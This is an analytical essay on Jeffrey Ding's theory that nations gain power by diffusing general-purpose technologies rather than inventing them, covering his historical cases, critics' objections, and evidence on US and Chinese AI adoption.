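# Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory of technological power and the ChinAI newsletter

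## What the theory says and where it came from

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies change the balance of power between countries. His main argument, made in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), is that the countries that gain most from a technological revolution are those that put the new technology to use across their whole economy, and that which country invented it matters much less. He also writes ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing about artificial intelligence (AI).

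Ding started ChinAI in 2018, before he published the theory, while he was a doctoral researcher at Oxford. He worked there on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on long-term risks. He was then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and by February 2023 he was an assistant professor at George Washington. The newsletter's method has stayed much the same. Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute in an interview that each week he usually translates in full one article, government white paper or blog post that he enjoyed reading, and summarises it for English readers. The fourth-anniversary issue, from 2022, has the usual layout, with a note on who published the Chinese original, a list of takeaways, and a link to the full translation. The translated article is about why programmers at big Chinese technology companies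 dread turning 35.

In *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding describes the project as a bet that, on many questions about AI in China, the people who know most are Chinese and are already writing about it in Chinese. He picks what interests him, so the archive is more a reading list than a representative sample. It had reached issue 361 by June 2026.

In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Ding recalled studying the industrial revolutions for lessons about competition in AI. He said the evidence from each case went against the standard story, in which a country leads because it monopolises the inventions of some new industry. Some historians had been making similar arguments for years. In *The Shock of the Old* (2007), David Edgerton complained that people equate technology with invention and ignore the technology in use around them.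 In his reply to reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Ding names Edgerton as an inspiration and acknowledges debts to Nathan Rosenberg, Joel Mokyr and other historians. Two of the reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, note that the diffusion argument isn't necessarily new in economics either. They see the novelty in Ding's framework, which connects the spread of technology to engineering skills, and both to the rise of great powers.

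Ding published the argument in stages. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), first published online in March 2023, used the distinction between inventing and adopting to reassess China. A second article, *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, followed in 2024. On his *Research* page, Ding describes it as testing the standard explanation against his own across three industrial revolutions. The book appeared on 20 August 2024 with longer versions of those cases, a statistical analysis of a wider set of countries, and a chapter on AI in the United States and China. It won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations.

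### The question and its terms

Ding studies how technological revolutions change which country is economically strongest. He focuses on economic power transitions, periods in which one great power sustains much faster productivity growth than its rivals and overtakes the leader. Productivity here means how much an economy produces from what it puts in. Its growth is usually measured as growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. If output grows by 3 percent in a year, and extra workers and machines account for 2 percentage points, total factor productivity has grown by about 1 percent.

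Small differences in productivity growth matter a great deal if they last. If two countries start out equally productive, and productivity then grows at 2 percent a year in one and 1 percent in the other, the first will be nearly 50 percent more productive after forty years.

Ding counts a country as a great power if its economy is both large and efficient. Switzerland is efficient but too small to qualify, and a large population isn't enough by itself either. He favours indicators that combine total output with output per person. He focuses on economic strength because countries can convert it into other kinds of power, and he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that it is the most "fungible" form. Following the historian Paul Kennedy, he holds that countries first become economic leaders and then turn that lead into military and political influence.

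In this literature, innovation means inventing something new to the world or putting it to commercial use for the first time. Diffusion is the later spread of that technology through a country's firms and institutions. Ding's essay *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) defines innovation capacity as a country's ability to produce new-to-the-world advances. It defines diffusion capacity as the country's ability to spread and adopt advances across its economy, wherever they came from. Ding accepts "widespread adoption" as a synonym for diffusion, but he doesn't count a company as having adopted AI if one employee plays around with ChatGPT and the way the company works stays the same.

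The two rival explanations rest on different kinds of technology. According to one, a country becomes the leading economy by dominating a leading sector early. A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles or synthetic dyes. The other explanation rests on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, can be used in most industries and prompt further inventions there. (Ding shortens the term to "GPT", which is unrelated to OpenAI's models of that name.) He classes AI as a general-purpose technology because almost any industry might use it, but excludes electric vehicles because they belong to a single industry.

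### Two routes from a technology to national power

In the leading-sector account, an inventor or firm in one country makes a breakthrough, and an industry grows up around it. For a while nobody abroad can make the product as well or as cheaply, so the country's firms supply the world and earn monopoly profits. The industry expands quickly, sometimes becoming the country's largest, and lifts national growth soon after the invention. As foreigners learn the technique, competition reduces the profits, and the lead ends when they catch up or another country develops the next leading sector. The standard examples are Britain with cotton, Germany with chemicals, and Japan with cars and consumer electronics.

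If power shifts this way, a government should educate a scientific elite, back the firms at the technological frontier and stop their secrets from leaking. Ding tends to caricature this view a little, with talk of "heroic inventors" and brilliant Silicon Valleys. But its logic is respectable, because monopoly profits are real and countries do lose them to imitators.

In Ding's own account, the invention can be made anywhere. Early versions of a general-purpose technology do little for productivity because firms fit them into arrangements designed for something else. His usual example is electricity in American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Manufacturers first used electricity to run machines in groups, which left much of the old layout in place. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged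 the factory floor. Cheap power also required better steam turbines, central generating stations and utilities to sell the current.

Each industry needs its own complementary inventions and reorganisation, and established interests may resist both. Ding puts the delay between the electric dynamo and the American productivity gains at about four decades. A gap between countries opens only at the end of such a period, and it favours the country where the most industries have made these changes.

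The two accounts give the spread of technology nearly opposite roles. In the leading-sector story, diffusion is mainly what happens abroad, and it ends the leader's advantage. In Ding's, diffusion at home is what creates the advantage. He told ECIPE that the accounts differ in four ways:

| | Leading-sector account | Ding's diffusion account |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Almost immediate, while the new industry is growing fastest | Late, often decades after the invention |
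| Phase of advantage | Innovation: who invents or commercialises first | Diffusion: who adopts most widely |
| Breadth of growth | One or two industries | Many industries across the economy |
| Institutions required | Elite research, close ties to key firms, protection of secrets | Education and training that widen the pool of engineers |

The first three rows make the theory testable. If cotton made Britain the leader, British productivity growth should have come early and from cotton. If the use of iron machinery did, growth should have come later and from many industries at once.

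Ding argues that countries can still adopt a new technology at different speeds, even though ideas now cross borders in days. He cites a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that new techniques were travelling faster between the leading firms of different countries, but that the gap between those firms and the rest had grown inside each country. This suggests that the bottleneck has moved to diffusion within countries, which is the focus of Ding's theory. He accepts that the delay between a technology's arrival and its effect on productivity has shortened somewhat since the age of steam, but he still expects a long one for AI. He dates its start to 2012, when a program called AlexNet proved the strength of deep learning in an image-recognition contest. In 2025 he did not foresee a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI first. He says one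 of the points people challenge most is how far the historical timetable applies to AI.

### Why engineers are central

The last row of the table matters most in practice. It covers what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. These engineers are seldom famous, but they can make an existing machine or model work in a brewery or a hospital. According to the theory, a country needs many of them, spread across industries that have little else in common.

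The job is both to supply these people and to standardise what they know. When a technology is new, the people who built it hold much of the knowledge about it, in a form that suits their own industry. A course of study turns that knowledge into general principles, with a shared vocabulary and methods. An engineer in a distant industry can then adopt an advance without having worked with its inventor, and can report problems in terms the technology's makers understand. Those reports matter because a general-purpose technology improves partly through its uses. Ding often frames this as a question of whether implementers and innovators talk to each other.

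New technologies have tended to produce new disciplines, such as mechanical engineering after mechanisation, electrical engineering after electrification, and computer science after the computer. The teaching has taken very different forms. In Britain's industrial revolution, much of it happened in evening lectures and mechanics' institutes, which were adult colleges. In America, it happened in the late nineteenth century at places such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cornell and the land-grant universities, and later in computer science degrees. Ding replies to Drezner and colleagues that the teaching serves the same function whatever its form. He also concedes that he has not specified which arrangements work and which fail. This gap makes good skill infrastructure easier to recognise afterwards than to design.

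Chemistry before the First World War illustrates the mechanism. Germany dominated the chemical industry, the most science-based industry of the period. Its firms led the world in making and exporting synthetic dyes, and the best American chemistry students went to German universities for their doctorates. According to the leading-sector account, a country with these strengths should become an economic leader.

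In the United States, MIT and other schools used the same science to build a discipline of chemical engineering around processes, such as crystallisation, that are common to many kinds of production. An engineer who understood crystallisation could apply it in a food plant or an oil refinery, whereas knowing how to make a particular dye was useful only for making that dye. American chemical engineers worked in food preservation, petroleum and other industries outside traditional chemical manufacturing. Between 1870 and 1913 the United States overtook Britain in total factor productivity, while Germany did not, despite its success in dyes.

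The German half of this comparison is stronger because it shows that a country could dominate the leading science-based industry of the age and still not become the most productive economy. The American half shows how a discipline carries knowledge between industries, but chemical engineering alone can't explain America's rise, and Ding doesn't claim that it does. He attributes more of that rise to interchangeable manufacturing, the production of parts so uniform that any one fits any machine of its type, which spread through American industry in the same decades.

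Ding's theory also puts skills first partly for convenience, since engineers are easier to count and compare than workplace reorganisation or vested interests. Ding says he chose skills partly because human capital is involved in every other institution that affects adoption, and he regards it as one of the biggest bottlenecks. When a ChinaTalk interviewer pressed him on the willingness to redesign workplaces, he agreed that reorganisation and vested interests matter too, but said they are hard to measure and vary by industry.

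### How far the claim reaches

Ding's question is narrower than his title, as he readily admits. He asks how technology drove a country's rise, if it did. He doesn't try to explain fully why Britain or America became powerful, and he mostly sets aside general theories about geography or political institutions. He compares advanced economies competing for the lead in productivity, so readers can learn little from his comparisons about how a poor country begins to industrialise.

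In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Ding (2023) said that his argument has less bearing on prestige, control of supply chains and military strength. Being first may matter most in those areas. But he pointed out that an army that fields an advanced system before anyone else can be slow to spread it through its own units.

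He also told the commission that innovation and diffusion often go together. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it, and a country that only copies may lack the tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, behind the original work. In many cases, it therefore makes little difference which one an analyst measures. The two diverge when adoption depends on other factors, such as openness to trade, the level of schooling or the institutions that move technology between organisations. These factors sometimes let latecomers adopt faster than pioneers.

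To show that adoption deserves separate attention, Ding cites an estimate that 93 percent of the growth in total factor productivity in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. This probably supports his argument a little less than it seems to. A small country does a tiny share of the world's research and will get nearly all its ideas from elsewhere whatever its policies, but the theory is about the largest economies, which invent a good deal themselves. A more relevant study he cites found that measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending and patenting did.

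Ding says a rising power has a diffusion deficit when its capacity to innovate is well ahead of its capacity to diffuse innovations, and a diffusion surplus when the reverse is true. He finds a deficit in the Soviet Union after the Second World War and in China today. His example of a surplus is the United States in the late nineteenth century, when it was still sending its chemists to Germany.

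## The historical evidence and its critics

Ding tests the predictions of the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead of its rivals in the first, and the United States overtook Britain in the second. In the third, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding also checks each case against two other explanations from political science. One is that foreign threats push governments to modernise, and the other is that different kinds of capitalism suit different kinds of technology.

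Japan is the most useful case for telling the accounts apart because it had strong new industries without wide adoption. Successful countries usually have both, which makes it hard to know which mattered. Wei and Solingen point out in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues that Japan also helps address the worry that countries with early monopolies are simply more likely to spread technology at home.

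Ding developed his theory while working on these three cases, which his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), already covers. One would expect them to fit the theory fairly well, so they are a weaker test of it than cases he had picked after writing it down.

### Britain, 1780 to 1840

In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argues that the spread of iron machinery through the whole economy, though slower than the growth of cotton, did more to put Britain ahead of France and the Netherlands. Cotton is the more obvious explanation for Britain's rise because spinning moved from cottages into mills, output rose sharply, and cotton goods made up about half of British exports by 1830.

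Iron became much cheaper after Henry Cort patented a coal-based refining method in 1784. Machine builders could then replace wooden parts with iron ones, which kept their shape and could run faster. The same workshops and metal-cutting tools could make machinery for mines, paper mills and cotton mills.

The timing of Britain's growth favours Ding. Over the past few decades, economic historians have lowered their estimates of British growth before about 1830, which makes the acceleration look late, even though cotton was already booming in the 1780s.

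It is less clear that growth was broad. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, who produced some of the lower estimates, concluded that most of the productivity gains came from a few industries, including cotton. Peter Temin disagreed in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), noting that Britain kept exporting many other manufactured goods, which would be odd if the industries making them had not improved. Ding's account depends on growth having been both late and broad, but the best-known arguments for each come from opposite sides of this dispute.

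The two accounts can also claim some of the same evidence. The contents pages of Ding's thesis list cotton, iron and steam power as candidate leading sectors, and iron, the steam engine and the factory system as candidate general-purpose technologies. To count iron in his favour, Ding therefore has to show that it helped Britain mainly through its use in other industries rather than through the profits of ironmasters.

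For the role of skills, Ding uses Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr's database of 759 British engineers and mechanics who improved existing inventions or adapted them to new jobs. Those who worked on machinery were more likely than those in textiles to share what they knew through publications and engineering societies. This fits Ding's mechanism well, because a technique kept secret inside one mill can't spread to other industries. The database helps explain why machinery knowledge travelled further than textile knowledge, but it covers only Britain, so Ding needs other evidence that French or Dutch mechanics shared less.

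### The United States, 1870 to 1914

This case covers both Germany's success in dyes, described earlier, and the spread of machine tools, powered machines such as lathes and milling machines that cut and shape metal. Manufacturers needed them to make interchangeable parts. Filing each part by hand until it fits is slow and depends on the worker's skill. A machine tool that cuts every part to the same size removes most of the filing, and lets a customer replace a broken part without sending the whole product back.

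American gunmakers developed many of these methods in the first half of the nineteenth century. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars adopted them because they had similar problems cutting metal. The toolmaker Brown & Sharpe, for example, designed its universal milling machine in 1862 to cut the grooves in drill bits used for making muskets, then sold it to makers of many other products. Toolmakers improved their machines to meet the demands of each new group of customers, and could pass those improvements on to the others.

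According to the figures Ding uses, machine intensity (how much machinery industry used relative to its workforce) was more than twice as high in the United States by 1907 as in Britain or Germany. This is the most direct evidence in the case because it measures use rather than invention, but it doesn't show why Americans used so much machinery. H. J. Habakkuk famously argued in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962) that scarce, expensive labour gave American employers a stronger reason to buy machines. The United States also had a huge home market for standardised goods. Either factor could have produced much of the gap even if the United States had had no more engineers than Britain.

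Ding also looks at which industries the growth came from. He cites an estimate that industries built around the period's "great inventions", such as electricity and the internal-combustion engine, accounted for only 29 percent of American productivity growth. This counts against a simple leading-sector account, in which most of the growth should come from those industries. Still, 29 percent isn't trivial, especially if they made up a much smaller share of the economy. The other 71 percent didn't all come from machine tools, and some of it probably came from unrelated improvements in farming, transport and trade. The figure is therefore better evidence that growth was broad than that any one technology caused it.

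Electricity came too late to explain this transition. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and most of the big gains from rearranging the factory floor came after the First World War. Electricity is Ding's usual example of a general-purpose technology, but it plays little part in his American case, which rests on machine tools and interchangeable parts. His British case rests more on iron machinery than on steam, which most people would name first. He has reasons for both choices, but the choices make it harder to believe that an observer at the time would have picked the right technology.

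The evidence on education is stronger. The United States had 6 engineering schools in 1862 and 126 by 1917. It had far more engineering students than Britain, where most engineers still learned the trade through apprenticeships. Professional bodies helped too. In 1864 William Sellers proposed a standard screw thread at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, and its gradual adoption let bolts from one supplier fit nuts from another.

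Germany is harder to fit into the theory, because it had excellent technical colleges and plenty of students. Ding argues that the training was too theoretical. The colleges wanted the prestige of universities and sought it partly by teaching more mathematics and abstract science. Some Germans made similar criticisms at the time, so Ding's judgment doesn't rest only on hindsight. Alois Riedler, a professor of engineering in Berlin, studied American colleges on a visit to the 1893 Chicago world's fair and came home arguing for more laboratories and practical work.

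How badly Germany did also depends on the measure. On his research page, Ding describes the book's second case as "America and Germany's overtaking of Britain", and by 1913 Germany had passed Britain in total output, though not in productivity. A reader who gives more weight to total output, or to the steel and chemicals Germany could use in a war, will see its strategy as less of a failure.

### Japan, 1960 to 2000

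By the 1980s Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips, and Japan's leading sectors had been growing faster than America's for decades. Dominating these industries was not enough to make Japan the most productive large economy. Its total factor productivity growth fell from 2.4 percent a year between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2 percent a year between 1991 and 2000.

Ding's explanation is that Japan was better at making information technology than at using it. Its manufacturers were advanced, but its shops, banks and other service businesses, which employed most of the workforce, used computers much less than their American counterparts did. This gap widened in the 1990s, just as American productivity growth was picking up.

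Ding traces this to the supply of software engineers. American universities made computer science a separate discipline early and taught it to many students, and American firms also hired many engineers from abroad. Japan had fewer people who could write software or adapt it to a particular business. Japanese companies also tended to commission custom software where an American company would buy a standard package, so their scarce engineers spent much of their time solving the same problems repeatedly.

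This is good evidence that a country can dominate important new industries without becoming the economic leader, but it is weaker as an explanation of Japan's slump. A country that is slow to computerise should miss out on an acceleration in productivity, which fairly describes the gap that opened with the United States after 1995. But there is no obvious reason why its existing productivity growth should nearly stop. Japan's share and land prices collapsed at the start of the decade, and banks kept lending to failing firms for years afterwards, tying up workers and capital that better firms could have used. The banking crisis probably explains more of the fall from 2.4 to 0.2 percent than slow computerisation does, though computers probably explain more of the gain in the United States.

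### A test across more countries

Three cases can't show whether the link between skills and adoption holds elsewhere, so Ding runs a statistical analysis across a broader group of countries in a chapter that wasn't part of his thesis. He tests whether software engineering skill infrastructure explains computerisation, or how widely a country uses computers. In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen describe the chapter as a check on how well the theory generalises, and Drezner counts the book's quantitative evidence as support for its argument.

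This addition matters because most of the countries were not among the cases that inspired the theory. Still, it tests only one part of the theory, the link between software skills and computer use. Even a close relationship wouldn't establish that computer use made a country more productive than its rivals, let alone more powerful. It also wouldn't show that the skills caused the computer use. Rich countries can afford both computers and computer science departments, and businesses that already use a lot of computers give students a reason to study software.

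### The reviewers' objections

The journal *Asia Policy* published reviews by Drezner and colleagues, along with Ding's reply, in October 2025. Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, once summarised the leading-sector view himself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes him as writing that great powers had historically become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". He now finds Ding persuasive in arguing that scholars have paid too much attention to those sectors.

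His main complaint is that the theory is useful only in hindsight. If nobody can tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose, the theory gives governments little to act on. Green technology, for instance, might be used more widely than AI and would probably need different institutions. Ding replies that researchers have ways to spot such technologies early. Sergio Petralia searches patents for words connected with a technology and counts how many technical fields those patents belong to. The European Commission has tried something similar with its list of "key enabling technologies".

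I think this reply is only partly convincing, because patents record where people invent things, and Ding's central argument is that invention is a poor guide to use.

A patent count might have pointed to steam and electricity in the nineteenth century rather than to the iron machinery and machine tools that Ding's cases rest on. Counting patents can narrow the list of candidates, but nobody has shown that it would have picked the right ones in time.

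Drezner also finds the theory "devoid of politics". New technologies create winners and losers, and he sees little in the book about the choices and trade-offs that governments face. Ding mostly accepts this and offers two ideas for further work. The first is that policies that spread technology have many scattered beneficiaries, while support for a single industry benefits a small group. The second is that decentralised education systems may respond faster when demand for skills changes. The first idea is promising, since it would explain why governments keep backing favourite industries even if that works less well. But both are still hypotheses, so they don't answer Drezner's objection.

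American history gives Drezner's point some support. President Buchanan vetoed a bill to fund the land-grant colleges in 1859. It became law in 1862, after most of the Southern members who had opposed it had left Congress to join the Confederacy. A theory that starts with the colleges leaves out the Civil War's part in creating this key piece of America's skill infrastructure.

Wei and Solingen raise a related problem, which is that Ding identifies good institutions partly by the fact that diffusion followed. They would like him to say beforehand which arrangements attract teachers, change courses and connect universities with industry. Ding's answer, described earlier, is that the function of the institutions has stayed the same. That is enough when he compares America with Britain and Japan, because he can count engineers or students without knowing which country came out ahead. It doesn't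 help with Germany, where the numbers were good and the argument depends on the quality of the training.

These critics also think Ding neglects the international system. A country may depend on foreign suppliers or technical standards, and a leading power may decide whether to let its technology spread. Ding doesn't address this in his reply. The omission matters for the Japanese case because Japan relied on the United States for its security and, under American pressure, signed an agreement in 1986 that restrained its chip exports.

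The sharpest exchange is about population. David Kang, a specialist in East Asia at the University of Southern California, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had only about a third as many people as the United States and would have needed three times the output per person to match total American output. Ding corrects the ratio to about half and says that he is comparing productivity combined with the size of the economy, not population. He adds that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s it reached about 85 percent of American GDP per person and 71 percent of total American GDP.

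Those two figures are inconsistent. A country with half the population and 85 percent of the output per person would have a little over 40 percent of the total output. The 71 percent figure for total output matches a comparison at 1995 market exchange rates, when the yen was exceptionally strong, while the 85 percent figure must allow for Japan's high prices. On a consistent measure, Japan was much further from matching the American economy than Ding suggests in his reply, and Kang is right that population was a large part of the reason.

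Ding still has the stronger argument about productivity. A small population can't explain why Japanese productivity growth collapsed in the 1990s, since the population had been small all along. Kang's other explanation, that Japan grew complacent and failed to reform its economy, is a more serious challenge to Ding's theory. Kang calculates that the economy grew by only 0.97 percent a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding doesn't respond to this explanation, and it fits the evidence on failing firms and their banks.

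Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, is friendlier but raises the awkward question of who decides what counts as successful adoption. Systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy in practice, and officials tend to overstate how well they work. Ding says Seow is right to probe this but doesn't propose a measure of successful adoption.

### The advice to governments

Drezner doubts that politicians will act on a theory whose rewards arrive decades later. Ding cites the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law best known for its semiconductor subsidies, as an example of the long-term investment he means, provided the government carries them out in full. He also says that his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect great powers, and that policymakers are responsible for using the answer. That is a fair defence of his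 historical work, but a weaker one of his policy recommendations.

Ding advises training more engineers who can apply AI, continuing to admit foreign students, and worrying less about advanced technology leaking to China. He calls turning away Chinese students self-destructive because they add to America's pool of AI engineers. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund, draws similar lessons, including that no country can expect to monopolise AI.

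Ding's cases support his advice on training and students most directly, and his advice on leaks is shakier. Britain, the winner in his first case, tried to guard its secrets for the whole period, banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. The bans worked badly. Samuel Slater left for America in 1789, having memorized the design of Arkwright's spinning machinery, and was soon running a mill in Rhode Island. This suggests that secrets are hard to keep, as Ding would expect, but also that a country can try to keep them while spreading technology at home. Whether it should try depends on how much the controls cost and on military risks that his theory doesn't cover.

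In 2025 Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, used the theory in an article about Britain. Its appeal is that a country that can't match American or Chinese spending on the most advanced AI can still try to adopt it quickly. Ding built his theory to explain which great power takes the lead, and faster adoption won't make Britain a contender again. But a medium-sized economy gets most of its new technology from abroad, so the case for concentrating on adoption may be stronger for Britain than for the United States.

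## Does China adopt technology less well than it invents it?

To show that China has a diffusion deficit, Ding has to measure inventing and adopting separately. He treats research spending, patents, scientific papers and the quality of the best universities as signs of innovation capacity. He judges diffusion capacity by how many firms or people use a technology and how closely companies work with universities and research institutes.

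He illustrates the difference with steel. Steelworks used to pour molten metal into moulds, let it set into ingots, then reheat the ingots and roll them into shape. In continuous casting, the metal sets as one long moving strand, ready for rolling, which saves fuel and leaves less scrap. Soviet engineers were among the first to run the process on an industrial scale, in the 1950s. But in 1980 the Soviet Union cast only 10.7 percent of its steel this way, while Japan cast 59 percent. A count of pioneering plants would have ranked the Soviet Union among the leaders despite its low adoption.

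### The Soviet precedent

In his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ding applies the same reasoning to the whole Soviet economy between 1950 and 1970. By the end of that period, the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. One comparison of countries across nine areas of technology ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them. In 1969 the CIA concluded that the technology used in every major branch of Soviet industry was, on average, behind that of the United States and Western Europe. Soviet productivity growth slowed in the following decade.

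The CIA's analysts reached this judgment before the slowdown was obvious, which partly answers Drezner's complaint that the theory works only in hindsight. Someone who looked at the use of technology instead of its invention could have been sceptical of Soviet prospects at the time.

The Soviet case gives less support to Ding's account of why diffusion fails. The Soviet Union employed more scientists and engineers than any other country, so a shortage of trained people can't be the main reason its factories used old equipment. Economists usually blame central planning. Joseph Berliner explained in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976) that managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets and risked losing them if they stopped a line to install new machinery. A country can evidently have plenty of engineers and still have a diffusion deficit, so evidence about skills in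 China may not be enough to show how well it adopts technology.

### The 2020 index calculation

Ding's broadest evidence on China comes from the Global Innovation Index, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes every year. The index ranks countries on dozens of separate indicators and combines them into one score. In his congressional testimony, Ding took the 2020 edition apart and sorted indicators into two groups. The research spending of a country's top three firms went into the innovation group, for example, and the strength of links between businesses and universities into the diffusion group. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group. A lower number is better:

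| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China ranks about 2 places behind the United States on innovation but about 20 behind on diffusion, so the innovation ranking alone makes the two countries look nearly level.

Taken literally, the method also finds a diffusion deficit in the United States, with a gap of 15 places, so China's gap of 33 should be read with caution. Size probably explains part of the American gap. A huge country can have three superb universities and three firms with enormous research budgets even if the rest are mediocre, while small rich countries tend to do well on indicators that measure use per person. Any large economy might therefore look better at inventing than at adopting. If the American gap is a rough guide to this effect, China's remaining gap is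 about 18 places, which is still large.

Averaging ranks also loses information. A country that comes 5th on four indicators and 100th on a fifth has an average rank of 24, the same as a country that comes 24th on all five, so the average hides the first country's serious weakness. Ranks also don't show how far apart countries are, since ten countries with almost identical scores still occupy ten places. And the result depends on which indicators go into each group, a choice that involves judgment because, as Ding himself says, inventing and adopting overlap.

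Income also complicates the comparison. China was much poorer per person than the United States in 2020, and poorer countries generally have fewer computers and less schooling. A rank of 47 on diffusion may be respectable for a middle-income country. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024) plots countries' overall scores against income per person for this reason. China could have a gap because it is unusually good at inventing for its income, even if it is not unusually bad at adopting. This matters little for Ding's immediate argument that innovation indicators overstate China's strength. It matters more for his forecast that China is unlikely to sustain its rise, because a country with ordinary diffusion for its income may still have a lot of room to catch up.

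More recent editions don't settle the question. WIPO (2025) ranked the United States third and put China in the top ten for the first time, up from 14th in 2020. But the overall rank combines both kinds of indicator, so it can rise while the gap between them stays the same. IPWatchdog's *China Outshines U.S. With More Top Innovation Clusters* (2026) reports that China had 25 of the world's top 100 innovation clusters in 2026, against 20 for the United States. WIPO picks these clusters using measures such as publications and research investment, so they are further evidence that China is strong at inventing, which is not in dispute.

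### Cloud computing, software and skills

Ding's more specific evidence concerns digital technologies that came before the current wave of AI. One is cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power and storage over the internet, and which is one of the main ways ordinary businesses get access to AI. Ding reports in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that more than 85 percent of American firms used it in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. He blames government policy for part of the difference. Censorship and rules that keep data inside China made foreign cloud services hard for small firms to use, and large state-owned companies were reluctant to hand their data to outsiders. More engineers wouldn't remove these obstacles, because they are political.

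He also found that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots. According to a 2020 report, fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations. Ding regards China's successes with mobile payments and high-speed rail as exceptions to the general pattern.

Much of this evidence is now old, most clearly the evidence on robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world total and between eight and nine times the number in the United States. China's manufacturing workforce is larger by roughly the same multiple, so the two countries installed about the same number of robots per manufacturing worker. "Slow to adopt" is therefore a poor description of Chinese factories today.

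To measure AI skills, Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 and China had 29. He treats having one such researcher as the minimum standard for a university that can train average AI engineers, because total graduate numbers ignore the quality of teaching. But publishing at a top conference indicates research strength, and a college with no such researcher might still teach people to install a model in a hospital. The count may also miss some Chinese universities because it comes from CSRankings, a website whose contributors enter the names of academics.

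His other evidence on skills is more convincing. From 2015 to 2019, researchers at American companies and universities wrote more than twice as many AI papers together as their Chinese counterparts did, which is directly relevant to whether implementers and innovators talk to each other. China also spent a smaller share of its GDP on public education in 2018 than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, though it spent a far larger share on research than any of them. This is roughly what one would expect from a government that cares more about inventing technology than adopting it.

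China has since expanded AI teaching quickly. The education ministry created an undergraduate AI major in 2018 and approved the first 35 programmes in 2019, and by 2024 more than 500 universities had one. The first students graduated from the four-year course in 2023, too late to affect any of Ding's figures. The quality of the new programmes is harder to judge. Ding cites a white paper by Zhejiang University and the technology company Baidu which found that many universities lacked the computing power and data to give students practical experience.

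### How much each country uses AI

Figures on AI use differ so much that either country can appear to be ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a McKinsey survey from March 2025 in which use was almost equal, at 56 percent of respondents in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. It also cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 percent in the United States. The Chinese share would be about 150 million people. Yet Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports that the country's official internet agency counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population.

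A month or two of growth can't explain a fourfold difference. Microsoft starts with data on more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for people who use other devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). This probably misses a lot of use in China, where many people go online mainly by phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of the country. It is fairer to compare the official Chinese figure with a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that 54.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. Since the Chinese percentage includes children and pensioners, the two countries may be fairly close.

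Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts American AI use at 31.3 percent in the first quarter of the year, 21st in the world, even though the United States leads in developing the technology. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1 percent. These figures support Ding's view that inventing a technology is different from adopting it, but they fit poorly with his view that America is much better than China at adopting it. He could reply that opening a chatbot isn't adoption in his sense.

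Figures for businesses ought to get closer to that, but they are even harder to compare. The newsletter China Innovation Watch, citing the research firm IDC, reports that AI use in Chinese industry rose from 9.6 percent to 47.5 percent in a year. The US Census Bureau found in August 2025 that about 10 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. It surveys firms of every size and kind, including restaurants and plumbers, so the American figure was bound to be lower. The fivefold rise in China is also more plausible if it counts firms that have started a trial, rather than only those that have reorganised production.

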